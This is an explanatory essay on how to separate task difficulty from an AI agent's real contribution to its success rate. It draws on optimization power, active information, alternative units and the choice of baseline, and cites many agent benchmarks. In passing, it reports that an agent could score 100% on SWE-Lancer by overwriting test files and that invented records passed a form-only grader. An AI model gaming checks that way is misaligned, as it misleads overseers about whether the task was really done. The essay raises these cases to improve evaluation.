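# Separating task difficulty from system contribution in AI agents' success rates

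## What a single success rate leaves out

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act in an environment over many steps, such as by reading files, running commands or filling in web forms. Developers and outside testers measure agents by setting them tasks, and usually report the results as a single success rate, the percentage of tasks completed. This rate depends both on how likely each goal was without the agent and on how much the agent's actions raised that probability. A capable agent given hard goals can therefore have the same success rate as a mediocre agent given goals that would probably have been met anyway.

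### How testers arrive at a success rate

The scaffold, which many authors call the "harness", is the software around the model. It consists of prompts, tools, memory, retries and checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) says that the scaffold builds the model's context, calls tools, tracks state, and schedules checks and recovery. A task is a single problem with a defined starting point and defined criteria of success. An attempt is one run of an agent on one task, from a fresh start. The grader is the procedure that marks an attempt as a success or a failure, and a benchmark is a collection of tasks with their graders. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses nearly the same vocabulary, with "trial" for attempt. It also points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and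 the scaffold working together.

The same guide contains a made-up coding task that shows how the parts fit together. A flaw in a program's login code lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty. The agent receives a copy of the program and is told to fix the flaw. It reads the files that handle logins, edits one, runs the program's tests, perhaps edits again, and stops. The grader then runs two tests of its own, one with an empty password and one with a null value (no entry at all). In a simplified version of the task, the attempt succeeds if the program rejects both; Anthropic's full version also checks the code quality, the security log and the tools the agent used. The next attempt starts from the original, flawed program. Testers repeat attempts because language models choose their output partly at random, so the agent may take another route and end with a different result.

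The grader in the simplified version checks only the program's final state. This is useful because, as Anthropic notes, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but what matters is whether the reservation exists in the database. However, this kind of grader doesn't check how the program reached that state, so an attempt counts as a success even if the goal would have been reached without the agent.

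### The same 20% on two different tasks

In an invented example, a tested agent succeeds in 40 of 200 attempts at a task, or 20%. The testers also run a simpler agent on the same task, with the same grader, and it succeeds in 4 of 200 attempts, or 2%. The simpler agent is the reference, which is what the testers compare the tested agent with. The reference could also be no action at all, random action, or a person.

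Let p0 be the probability of reaching the goal under the reference, and p1 the probability of reaching it with the tested system in one attempt. The counts give estimates of about 0.02 for p0 and 0.20 for p1. With 200 independent attempts each, the usual standard error is about one percentage point for p0 and just under three for p1.

On a second invented task, the tested agent again succeeds in 40 of 200 attempts, but the reference succeeds in 38. A results table would show 20% for both tasks, even though the tested agent made a rare outcome about ten times as likely on the first and made almost no difference on the second. The second task's gap of two successes in 200 is well within what chance produces.

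τ-bench tests agents on customer-service requests, and some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should recognise this and refuse. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a trivial agent that returns empty responses scored 38% on the airline part of the benchmark. An agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had scored 35%. The trivial agent could not look anything up or apply any ticket rule, but the grader marked its empty responses correct on the impossible tasks. A reader who saw only the 35% would have taken it as a sign of modest competence and could not have known that an agent that did nothing scored higher.

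Some benchmarks score agents relative to a trivial baseline. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents must label large datasets on a limited budget. An agent's score is its improvement over the baseline, as a fraction of the improvement a perfect result would achieve. An agent that submits only fallback answers therefore scores zero.

Others inspect what the agent did. *ISO-Bench* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can speed up real software, uses the category "lucky win" for attempts in which the performance figure is good although the agent worked on the wrong code or made no optimisation. It excludes these attempts from its count of true successes, whereas a count based on the performance figure alone would include them. A do-nothing baseline measures how often the goal comes about without any action, while inspection can show that a particular agent did act, but that its actions had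 little to do with the part of the program it was supposed to improve.

### Two meanings of difficulty

People would naturally call the first invented task more difficult than the second. "Difficult" has two common meanings here, and people often switch between them.

In one sense, a goal is difficult if it is unlikely under a reference. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives a general version of this measure. It is the base-2 logarithm of 1/s, where s is the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as preferred as the one achieved. This measures how surprising the outcome would be if nothing had been steering towards it. For a task graded pass or fail, the analogous share is p0.

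A logarithm in base 2 is a count of halvings. Start from certainty, a probability of 1, and halve it: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8. One in eight is three halvings away from certainty, so

−log₂(1/8) = 3,

and the unit is the bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reads the scale in the same way: two bits mean that the default probability of doing this well was one in four. A probability of 2% lies between five halvings (3.125%) and six (about 1.56%), at roughly 5.6. The scale is convenient because halvings add where probabilities multiply, and this is what later allows a split of a goal's unlikelihood into the part that the agent removed and the part that remains.

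On the other meaning, a task is difficult if many test-takers fail it. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, define it as the proportion of a set M of language models that answer problem p wrongly:

D_M(p) = (number of models in M that fail p) / (number of models in M).

They stress that the difficulty value depends on M. Their M contained eight language models, and they compared the resulting difficulties with labels derived from human data on two sets of 500 mathematics problems each. The rank correlations were 0.354 and 0.535 (1 would mean the same order). The two orderings therefore partly agree, but a fair number of problems that are hard for people are not especially hard for these models, or the reverse.

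In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of individual benchmark questions from models' results. According to *New Report*, a summary of that work by NIST, the US standards institute, the difficulty of the GPQA-Diamond science questions for 22 language models was only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned. NIST leaves open whether this is because people and models find different questions hard or because the writers' labels are inaccurate even for people.

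The gap can be far larger on agent tasks. *OS-Marathon* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen on very long, repetitive jobs. Human evaluators completed 82.62% of the tasks, the best agent completed 11.53%, and every other agent stayed below 3%. Whether these tasks are hard or routine depends on who attempts them. Difficulty labels can hide this dependence. *BenchTrace* (2026) labels its tasks easy, medium or hard based on how far agents got and how often they won, and agents won 41.8% of the time on its one "easy" task.

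A task can be very hard relative to a baseline such as random action but easy for the population of agents, or the reverse. Suppose a task asks an agent to open a file and type the eight-digit code it finds there. Random typing would hit the code once in a hundred million tries, which is between 26 and 27 halvings, yet practically every current agent would succeed. In the reverse case, an agent can pass the impossible requests in τ-bench by doing nothing, so their difficulty relative to no action is zero. But an agent that changes the ticket anyway will fail, and the task would look hard if the population consisted of such agents.

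Yudkowsky notes that people tend to judge improbability relative to what their own minds do without effort, so a solution that seems obvious to them hardly seems improbable, even if a chimpanzee would struggle to find it. Improbability is also different from effort. A reader's comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of two buttons side by side, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but their outcomes would receive very different numbers of bits.

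Part of the confusion is understandable because the meanings coincide under one choice of reference. If p0 is the success rate of a pool of other agents on the task, a low p0 is the same fact as a high failure rate in the pool. Even then, p0 is specific to that pool. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) notes that the share of correct answers, the classical measure of difficulty in educational testing, depends on the sample of test-takers, and that item response theory tries to avoid this by modelling ability and difficulty separately. The resulting estimate may be called a fitted difficulty.

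A raw success rate identifies neither kind. The tested agent's 20% estimates only p1. It is compatible with a p0 of zero, 2%, 19% or, as on τ-bench, something higher than p1. The same 20% could also come from a weak agent on a task that most other agents in the population solve or from a strong agent on a task that the rest fail, because one rate cannot determine both the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes a success probability as a measure of difficulty relative to the evaluated agent and grader. That is a legitimate quantity, but it would be different for another agent, or for the same agent under a stricter grader.

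### One task and the average over many

The hypothetical 20% is the success rate on one task, whereas most published rates are averages over a benchmark. In *SkillBuffBench* (2026), for example, each task's score is the mean over its repeats, and the overall score is the unweighted mean over tasks, so running a task more often doesn't give it more weight.

Milletarì and Kundu give an example in which an agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on one task and 0.8 on another, and the first task makes up three quarters of the work. The agent's average success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, but it doesn't succeed 35% of the time on either task. Changing the mix of tasks would also change the average, even if the agent stayed the same.

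A 20% average over ten tasks could mean that the agent has a one-in-five chance on each task, or that it always solves two and never solves the other eight. Trying again might help in the first case, but in the second it would not help with any of the eight unsolved tasks. Real results also differ in this way. NIST describes two groups of questions in a reasoning benchmark, one about small tables of data and one about the validity of logical statements, on which a set of language models averaged roughly 83%. Compared with the logic questions, the models performed more consistently across attempts at the same table question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another.

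Comparing an agent with a reference doesn't solve the problem if the reference's success rate is also only an average. Suppose that, out of ten tasks, the reference always solves tasks 1 and 2, the tested agent always solves tasks 3 and 4, and each fails everything else. Both average 20%, so the tested agent appears to contribute nothing. But it raised the success rate from 0% to 100% on two tasks and lowered it from 100% to 0% on two others. Milder versions of this seem to be common. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold can change which tasks get solved without improving the overall score. Its analysis gives an 84% probability that task-specific variation is larger across scaffolds than across models. It is therefore best to define p0 and p1 for a single task, with any averaging done afterwards and reported openly.

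A benchmark average can also be ambiguous about which tasks it describes. NIST distinguishes accuracy on the fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. More attempts at the same tasks can make the first estimate as precise as desired, but they leave the second uncertain because they add no new tasks. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu obtained a standard error of 0.073 for the wider population's average. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, which is much too small. Likewise, the 200 attempts in the invented example measure success on one task fairly well but give no direct evidence about any other.

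### What can raise the rate without a better model

A team could report more than 20% on the invented task without changing the model. It could allow more attempts and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds, a measure called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. It could also change the scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a trial of the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench on 15 of its retail tasks, with one attempt per task. Changing only the scaffold shifted GPT-4o's success rate by up to 0.267, or four of the 15 tasks. With so few tasks, this is a rough estimate of the effect.

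Human help can also raise a success rate. Halfway through the login task, an engineer might tell the agent which file to edit, and the grader would still record an ordinary success. The team could also run the agent many times and publish only the best run. *DFT-Agent Bench* (2026), which tests agents on calculations in computational materials science, includes some best-of-many values in its table of past results, with the caution that they are not equivalent to an estimate from a balanced, fixed number of repeats.

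## Measuring difficulty and contribution in bits

On the invented task, the reference reaches the goal in 2% of attempts, the tested agent in 20%, and a perfect agent would reach it in 100%. Going from 2% to 100% takes a factor of 50. The tested agent supplies a factor of 10, which leaves a factor of 5:

1/p0 = (p1/p0) × (1/p1), here 50 = 10 × 5.

Logarithms turn products into sums, so the base-2 logarithm of both sides is

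log₂(1/p0) = log₂(p1/p0) + log₂(1/p1), here 5.64 = 3.32 + 2.32.

The left side is the task's difficulty in bits, which measures how unlikely the goal is under the reference. On the right, log₂(p1/p0) is the agent's contribution in bits, which measures how much it raises that probability, and log₂(1/p1) is the shortfall, which measures how unlikely the goal remains with the agent. Difficulty therefore equals contribution plus shortfall. The reference's success rate is 5.64 halvings below certainty, and the agent's is 3.32 doublings above the reference's.

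The identity is algebra, so it holds for any two probabilities above zero and no experiment can refute it. But a badly chosen reference or a poor estimate can still make all the numbers useless.

If the agent always succeeds, the shortfall is zero and the contribution equals the whole difficulty. If the agent does exactly as well as the reference, it contributes nothing. An agent that did worse, succeeding in 1% of attempts, would contribute −1 bit because it would halve the reference's chance. A success rate of zero doesn't convert to a finite number of bits, so a reference without a single success gives no finite estimate of difficulty.

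On the second invented task, the reference succeeds in 38 of 200 attempts, so the difficulty of 2.396 bits splits into a contribution of 0.074 bits and a shortfall of 2.322 bits. The shortfall is the same as before because it depends only on p1.

Two decimals suggest more precision than the counts support. With five reference successes instead of four, the difficulty would be 5.32 bits and the contribution 3.00. With three, they would be 6.06 and 3.74.

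### Optimization power and the default distribution

The difficulty term is Yudkowsky's optimization power for a successful attempt, where p0 is the share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved.

In a finite space, one can find the share by counting outcomes, so the second best of eight scores log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. *Measuring Optimization Power* also allows the outcomes to be weighted, and Yudkowsky interprets the weights as the outcomes' probabilities in the absence of optimization. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel build this weighting into the definition by assuming a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent doesn't act or takes some default action. The score is then the negative logarithm of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved.

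The discussion under their post gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. The room's owner is almost certain that it would stay untidy without the robot, and gives "tidy" a default probability of 1/2048 and "untidy" 2047/2048. The robot then tidies the room. Since 2048 is 2^11, the result is worth 11 bits.

Counting the two states would have given log₂(2/1) = 1 bit, however unlikely rooms are to tidy themselves. Counting every possible arrangement of the socks and books would have given another number. With the default distribution, the result no longer depends on how one divides up the outcomes. In terms of the identity, the room's difficulty is 11 bits, and a robot that always succeeds contributes all 11. A robot that succeeds half the time contributes 10 bits, leaving a shortfall of 1.

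Contribution compares the agent's success probability with the reference's, so it differs from average optimization power, which is an average over results. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines the optimization power of an action as the expected score of its outcomes. On the invented task, each success scores 5.64 bits and each failure scores zero, because every outcome is at least as good as a failure. The tested agent therefore averages 0.20 × 5.64 = 1.13 bits per attempt, while its contribution is 3.32 bits. The reference averages 0.11 bits, although its contribution relative to itself is zero.

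Yudkowsky also treats optimization power as evidence of an optimizer. A very improbable outcome that ranks high in some preference ordering suggests that something was optimizing for it. A reader objects in a comment under his post that this inference requires the outcome's probability with an optimizer as well as without one. Suppose every optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though an outcome at least that good has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring without one.

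For a pass/fail task with a measured p1, the contribution already includes this second probability. Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer (2022), in *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning*, point out that log(p1/p0) is the log likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses when one knows only that the target was reached. If someone finds a solved copy of the invented task and doesn't know which agent produced it, the success favours the tested agent over the reference by a factor of 10, or 3.32 bits. A failure favours the reference by a factor of only 0.98/0.80, or 0.29 bits.

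### Active information

Dembski and Marks (2009) published the same identity under other names in *Conservation of Information in Search*. They call the difficulty of finding a target by random search "endogenous information", the difficulty that remains for a better-informed search (the shortfall) "exogenous information", and the difference between the two (the contribution) "active information". Their reference is usually uniform random search, though they allow other baselines.

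The paper's example is a lock with five wheels, each numbered from zero to nine. It has 100,000 combinations, so eight different tries open it with probability 0.00008, which corresponds to 13.6 bits. If the searcher knows that all five digits are even, only 3,125 combinations remain, and eight tries succeed with probability 0.00256, or 8.61 bits. The hint is worth 5.00 bits, one for each wheel on which it halves the options. If the searcher wrongly believed that all the digits were odd, the chance of success would drop to zero.

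The measure comes from the debate over intelligent design, the view that features of living things point to a designer. When the paper appeared, *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature* (Dembski, 2009) presented it as support for intelligent design. The broader argument is that a search can't beat blind search on average without information about the problem, so an evolutionary process that does far better must have received that information from somewhere.

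Mathematicians had already criticised Dembski's earlier work along these lines, which used the no-free-lunch theorems to argue against evolution by natural selection. These theorems state that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (Häggström, 2005) examined the argument's model assumptions and concluded that it had no relevance to evolutionary biology. Häggström's later reply to Dembski and Marks concerned the uniform baseline. *Häggström* (2007), a post on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, makes the point in its heading that a uniform distribution is a model assumption.

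Another complaint is about the word "information". Tellgren (2007), in *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*, observes that the three quantities are probabilities with a logarithm applied and a new name. Tom English argued in the blog post *Work is not information* (2009) that the name can mislead. Someone who guesses a DNA sequence by rolling a four-sided die shows no knowledge of the problem. Making 1,000 guesses instead of one raises the chance of a hit about a thousandfold, which adds about 10 bits of active information, but the guesser has only done more work and knows no more than before. Dembski and Marks count repeated blind guesses as a source of active information, and they use the term both for knowledge built into a search and for the number that is supposed to measure it.

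Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, accept a later version of the theorems, by Dembski, Ewert and Marks, but dispute what follows from them. They imagine a simple organism with a DNA sequence of 1,000 bases. Each base could change to any of three others, so every sequence has 3,000 neighbours that differ from it by one base. The organism starts at a random sequence and moves once, to the fittest neighbour, if that is an improvement. It reaches the single fittest sequence if it starts there or at any of its 3,000 neighbours, so it is 3,001 times as likely to succeed as a random draw.

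By the formula above, that one uphill step is worth about 11.6 bits. Those bits arise because sequences differ in fitness and the organism moves to fitter ones, so no one had to put them in by design. Felsenstein and English add that ordinary physics makes fitness change fairly smoothly from one sequence to the next, which helps a climber much more. Their follow-up on The Panda's Thumb, *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015), grants that the paper itself may not claim that a designer had to set this up, but says its readers are meant to draw that conclusion.

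I think the critics are right about the inference, but that their criticism doesn't affect the identity. A contribution of 3.32 bits measures the size of a difference between two success rates, not its cause. Anyone who evaluates AI agents could make the same mistake by concluding from the 3.32 bits alone that the tested agent knows more, or reasons better, than the reference.

### How rare large contributions are

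Montañez (2016), in *The Famine of Forte*, uses active information to show that large contributions are rare among all possible search strategies. He represents a strategy as a probability distribution over a finite set of possible outcomes. For a fixed target that contains a share p of the outcomes, a uniform random draw succeeds with probability p. He proves that at most a fraction p/q of all strategies succeed with probability q or more. In bits, at most a fraction 2^(−b) of strategies gain b bits or more over the random draw.

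This follows from averaging. The average success probability across all strategies, counted equally, is exactly p, because the full collection favours no outcome. If more than a fraction p/q of them had a success probability of at least q, these alone would raise the average above p. A gain of 3.32 bits means that q is ten times p, so at most one strategy in ten can achieve it. The actual share can be far lower. With 50 outcomes and a single target, only about one strategy in 56,000 has a success probability of at least 20%.

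This has limited consequences for a real evaluation, because nobody chooses agents by drawing from all possible strategies. Felsenstein and English note that a similar collection of searches includes ones that ignore fitness or move away from it, and that any process that moves toward higher fitness belongs to a tiny minority. Developers train models on material related to the tasks, and the agent reads the instructions before it acts. The one in ten therefore shouldn't be read as the probability that the tested agent got its 3.32 bits by luck, which depends on the counts, 40 and 4 out of 200.

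The theorem doesn't limit what a well-informed agent can gain, either. Another result in the same paper bounds the average success probability q when the search has access to some source of information:

q ≤ (I + D + 1) / difficulty.

Here I is the mutual information, in bits, between the target and the source, D measures how predictable the targets are in advance, and the 1 allows for luck. Difficulty is measured relative to a uniform draw. Suppose the difficulty is 20 bits, about one chance in a million, and all targets are equally likely, so D is zero. A success rate of 20% then requires at least 3 bits of information about the target, since (3 + 0 + 1)/20 = 0.20. More information raises this upper limit on the success rate, but an agent may fail to use the information it has.

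A large gain over blind search still requires some connection between the agent and the target. That connection could be general skill acquired in training, a hint in the task files, or a copy of the answer. The theorems apply equally to all three.

### Other units for a single attempt

The logarithm is convenient but not essential, as Felsenstein and English say of active information. The plain ratio p1/p0 = 10 contains the same information as 3.32 bits. Other units combine p0 and p1 differently, and which of two contributions is larger can depend on the unit.

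The simplest measure is the difference, p1 − p0 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points. It gives the number of extra successes to expect per 100 attempts, which is useful to someone who pays for each attempt and earns something from each success. Sam, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Decomposable Probability-of-Success Metrics in Algorithmic Search*, use both a difference from uniform sampling, which they call "bias", and the ratio in bits. They also allow the success probability to refer to the last step of a search rather than the average over all steps, which matches a grader that checks only the final state of an agent's task.

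Another unit divides the difference by the room for improvement that the reference leaves:

(p1 − p0)/(1 − p0) = 0.18/0.98 = 18.4%.

This is the percentage by which the failure rate falls, here from 98% to 80%. It is also the share of the reference's failures that the agent would have turned into successes, but only if the agent never failed where the reference would have succeeded. Separate attempts can't show whether that condition holds.

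The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The tested agent's odds of success are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 and the reference's are 0.02/0.98, about 0.0204, so the agent multiplies the odds by 12.25. This factor is the odds ratio. Its main advantage is that it is symmetric, unlike the ratio of probabilities. If you count failures instead of successes, you get the reciprocal, 1/12.25.

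The last unit compares the agent with repeated attempts by the reference. If n reference attempts are independent, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − p0)ⁿ. Setting this equal to the agent's failure probability, 1 − p1, and solving for n gives

n = −ln(1 − p1) / −ln(1 − p0) = 0.2231/0.0202 = 11.05.

The tested agent is thus about as likely to succeed in one attempt as the reference is to succeed at least once in 11 independent attempts. The number is slightly above 10 because some groups of reference attempts contain more than one success, and the extra successes don't count.

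Another invented task illustrates how much the choice matters. The reference succeeds on it 80% of the time and the tested agent 98%.

| Unit | From 2% to 20% | From 80% to 98% | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 18 points | 18 points | How many more successes per 100 attempts? |
| Ratio | 10 (3.32 bits) | 1.225 (0.29 bits) | How many times as likely is success? |
| Share of the room left | 18.4% | 90% | By what percentage does the failure rate fall? |
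| Odds ratio | 12.25 | 12.25 | By what factor do the odds of success rise? |
| Ratio of −ln(1 − p) | 11.05 | 2.43 | How many independent reference attempts equal one by the agent? |

The difference and the odds ratio are the same for both improvements. In bits, the contribution to the 2% task is more than eleven times as large as the contribution to the 80% task, but the improvement on the 80% task looks larger when measured by the share of remaining failures it eliminates.

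Bits are useful for measuring how much an agent raised the chance of reaching an unlikely goal, but they are a poor choice when the goal is already likely and failures are serious. On the 80% task, the agent cuts failures from 20% to 2%, a factor of 10, but this is only 0.29 bits. If the failures were crashes, the factor of 10 would matter much more to the operator. A report that states both p0 and p1 lets readers calculate whichever unit they need.

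### Objections to measuring by outcomes

These units depend only on how often the goal comes about. An agent that repairs a program and an agent that finds the repaired version in a forgotten folder can have the same success rate, and therefore the same contribution. Even among honest attempts, the number of bits doesn't reflect the effort. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* compares a landscape with one hill to a landscape with many. If the landscapes are the same size, a random draw is equally unlikely to land on the highest point in either, but on the single hill an optimizer only has to keep climbing to reach it.

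Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring the size of the target, not how hard the space is for a particular search method. He also separates optimization power from how impressive people find a solution. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did their work once, while the machine has to find good moves again in every game. People tend to credit all its games together with no more effort than it took to write the program.

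Using a stronger reference in an evaluation answers part of this objection. If the reference is a simple hill climber instead of a random draw, the top of the single hill has a high p0, so reaching it earns few bits. On the landscape with many hills, the climber often gets stuck, so p0 is lower and an agent that reaches the top earns more. But if the reference agent never looks in the folder with the repaired program, an agent that does still gets credit for the full contribution, so somebody has to inspect the attempts.

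The environment poses a similar problem. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* notes that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A default distribution specific to each place can express this by assigning a taco a much lower probability in the desert. But the commenter worries that constructing the right default distribution is then nearly the whole problem. I find this convincing, because the testers have to judge what would have happened otherwise before they can apply the formula.

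Another objection is that the bits don't measure how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default. The second best scores log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a measure that accounts for these differences but doesn't find a satisfactory one.

Utilities, the numbers that express how good outcomes are, are hard to convert into bits because they have no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the preferences unchanged, so it should leave the measure unchanged too. One proposal measures each utility relative to the worst outcome. This removes the dependence on zero and unit, but adding a terrible outcome that never happens then changes the result. Another proposal, based on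 work by John Wentworth, converts utilities into probabilities. The difference in bits between two actions then equals the difference in their expected utilities, so doubling all the utilities also doubles the difference in bits.

For a pass/fail task, the split loses only the information that the grader already discarded, though that may be a lot. An attempt that leaves a program unchanged and an attempt that deletes its user database both count as failures. If the grader awards points, testers can choose a threshold and split the probability of reaching it. Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer define their targets this way, as all outcomes that score at least as high as some cutoff, which can come from an earlier result or be chosen beforehand. An agent could contribute 3 bits to reaching 50 points and nothing to reaching 90, so testers should state the threshold or report results for several.

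Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected most strongly that the number of bits depends on what the observer knows. Someone who understood a system completely would expect exactly what it does and would not be surprised by its results, which would seem to imply that the system does no optimizing at all.

This confuses two predictions. Knowing the room-tidying robot well makes it less surprising that the room ends up tidy with the robot there. But the 11 bits come from the probability that the room would be tidy without the robot, and knowing the robot better doesn't change that. If the owner lowered that probability from 1/2048 to 1/4096, the robot's score would rise to 12 bits.

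The number still depends on the owner's beliefs about a situation that didn't occur, and some commenters found it odd to measure a physical process by something that exists only in a mind. One reply was to replace the beliefs with a controlled experiment that records what happens in the messy room with the robot, and then in the same room, set up the same way, without it. Testers do this when they run the reference and the tested agent on the same task. Their p0 and p1 are estimates of frequencies, and two testers with different expectations would get the same counts from the same attempts.

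The frequencies depend on what the testers hold fixed. If they could fix every detail of the room and every random choice in the software, each arrangement would end the same way every time, and p0 and p1 could only be 0 or 1. A probability of 2% describes attempts that differ in some way, such as in the model's random choices or the state of a website. Anyone who wants to reproduce the 5.64 bits has to know what varied between attempts.

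## Choosing and measuring the reference

The p0 of 2% on the invented task is the success rate of one particular simpler agent. If the testers compared the tested agent with an idle computer or a programmer instead, they would get a different p0, and therefore a different difficulty and contribution. Only the shortfall would stay the same, at 2.32 bits. So before testers count any successes, they have to decide what takes the agent's place and what stays the same.

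### Random output and random action

Uniform random output is the simplest reference. It uses only a list of possible outputs and gives each the same probability. For the eight-digit code, p0 is one in 100 million, which can be calculated without running anything. This reference measures how small the target is relative to the list, so padding the list distorts the result. If someone added thousands of ways for the laws of physics to break down, every ordinary event would look like an impressive achievement.

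Random action keeps the environment and its rules and replaces only the agent's choices. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) measured this reference in simulated grid environments. At each step, a random agent without memory picked one of six kinds of action: a click at a random position, one of four directions, or nothing. In about 50 runs per environment, each limited to 1,000 steps, it reached the goal with an average probability of 0.399 across 43 planning tasks. On a task with exactly that p0, an agent that always succeeded would contribute only 1.3 bits.

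The word "uniform" doesn't fully specify a random agent. If an agent can click any of 100 grid positions or take one of five other actions, it clicks one time in six when it chooses evenly among the six kinds of action, but 95% of the time when it chooses evenly among all 105 actions. The step limit also affects how often a random agent succeeds. If the agent has a 0.1% chance of reaching the goal at each step, independently of earlier steps, it succeeds about 9.5% of the time within 100 steps (3.4 bits of difficulty) and about 63% of the time within 1,000 steps (0.7 bits).

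With unlimited time, random action reaches almost any goal in many small environments. A measure of how well a program pursues a goal can correct for this by looking at how long random action takes:

score = max(0, average of (R − 1/t)).

For each environment, R is the share of solvable starting points from which the program reaches the goal, and t is the number of steps after which random action has some chosen probability, say 50%, of being in a goal state. If the program succeeds from nine of ten solvable starting points, the score is 0.89 when t is 100, 0.40 when t is 2, and zero when t is 1.

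But the 50% threshold is arbitrary, and 1/t isn't a success probability. Splitting every step into two half-steps would double t and halve the correction without changing the task. If the testers fix a step limit, they can measure p0 directly and avoid both problems.

Random action can also do damage. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues scaled scores so that random action counted as 0 and human performance as 1. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that zero on this scale means different things in different environments. In the building game Minecraft, an agent that acts at random hardly changes the world, so it does only slightly worse than one with no impact. In other environments, random actions could cause a disaster, and an agent could then score well above zero by doing nothing.

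### No action and trivial agents

Under a no-action reference, the environment keeps running without the agent. This shows whether the goal would have been reached anyway, so it suits tasks such as repairing a server that may recover by itself. For tasks that require a reply, the nearest equivalent is an empty reply.

The trivial agent that gives empty replies scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks but only 6.0% on the retail tasks, where Zhu and colleagues found that fewer requests are impossible. More attempts didn't change its scores, because it does nothing every time and so gets the same result. Its p0 on any single task is therefore either 0 or 1, and where it is 1, a tested agent has nothing to contribute. The 38% is an average across the airline tasks, so it doesn't give the p0 of any single task.

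A trivial agent acts by a rule that requires none of the skill under test. Its results show how much of the score an agent can get without that skill. Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that outputs all the data it can find. It scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks, because some tasks only require the reply to contain a certain piece of text.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports a more extreme case from ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which agents collect and clean trade records. A script without any language model scored 96.8, while the models Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5. The scores were close partly because the scaffold did much of the task for the models. The grader also checked only the form of a submission, not whether its records were correct, so a set of invented records scored the same as the correct set.

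A high score for a trivial agent can be a reason to repair the grader. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% by overwriting the test files. With that agent as the reference, p0 would be 1 on every task, and no honest programmer could score above it. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through behavioural experiments, ran a script that presses random valid keys and found that it passed some checks too easily. After tightening two of these checks, dropping one and replacing another, *CogArena* ran the script ten times on each task. The script passed each remaining check in fewer than half of its sessions.

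Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark developers to publish results for both a trivial agent and a non-AI baseline such as human experts. Their example report for BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, gives 0% for an agent that does nothing and 92.96% for an expert. With both figures, a reader knows that doing nothing earns no points and that the tasks are feasible.

### Older agents and people

When the reference is an older or simpler agent, both agents face the same task and grader and usually have the same tools. The comparison measures what the new agent adds to what was already available, so the result goes out of date as better agents become common. It also depends heavily on which reference agent the testers pick.

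In *OS-Marathon*, the best agent, which ran on GPT-5.4, averaged 11.53%, against 2.78% for an agent built on GPT-5 and 0.56% for one built on Opus 4.5. On these averages, the best agent's contribution is 2.1 bits relative to the GPT-5 agent and 4.4 bits relative to the Opus agent. Relative to the human evaluators, at 82.62%, it is −2.8 bits. Five other agents completed nothing, so using any of them as the reference gives no finite value.

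People can serve as the reference by doing the task in the agent's place, as the evaluators in *OS-Marathon* did. If the tested system is a person who uses an AI, the natural reference is a person who doesn't. Testers then have to decide what else that person may use. If the person has only the task materials, the measured contribution of the AI includes whatever the person could have found with a search engine. If the person also has a search engine, manuals and ordinary software, the comparison measures what the AI adds to those tools. Someone deciding whether to buy the AI or restrict access to it usually needs the second comparison, because people will have ordinary tools either way.

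### Zero successes in 200 attempts

Suppose the testers of the invented task also run a do-nothing agent 200 times and it never succeeds. They can't conclude that p0 is zero. If p0 were p, and the attempts were independent, the probability of seeing no success would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰. This falls to 5% at

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 0.0149.

If p0 were higher than about 1.5%, a run of 200 failures would happen less than 5% of the time. This 95% upper bound on p0 means the difficulty is at least 6.1 bits. The run sets no upper limit on the difficulty, because we would also expect 200 failures if p0 were one in a million or if the goal were impossible without an agent.

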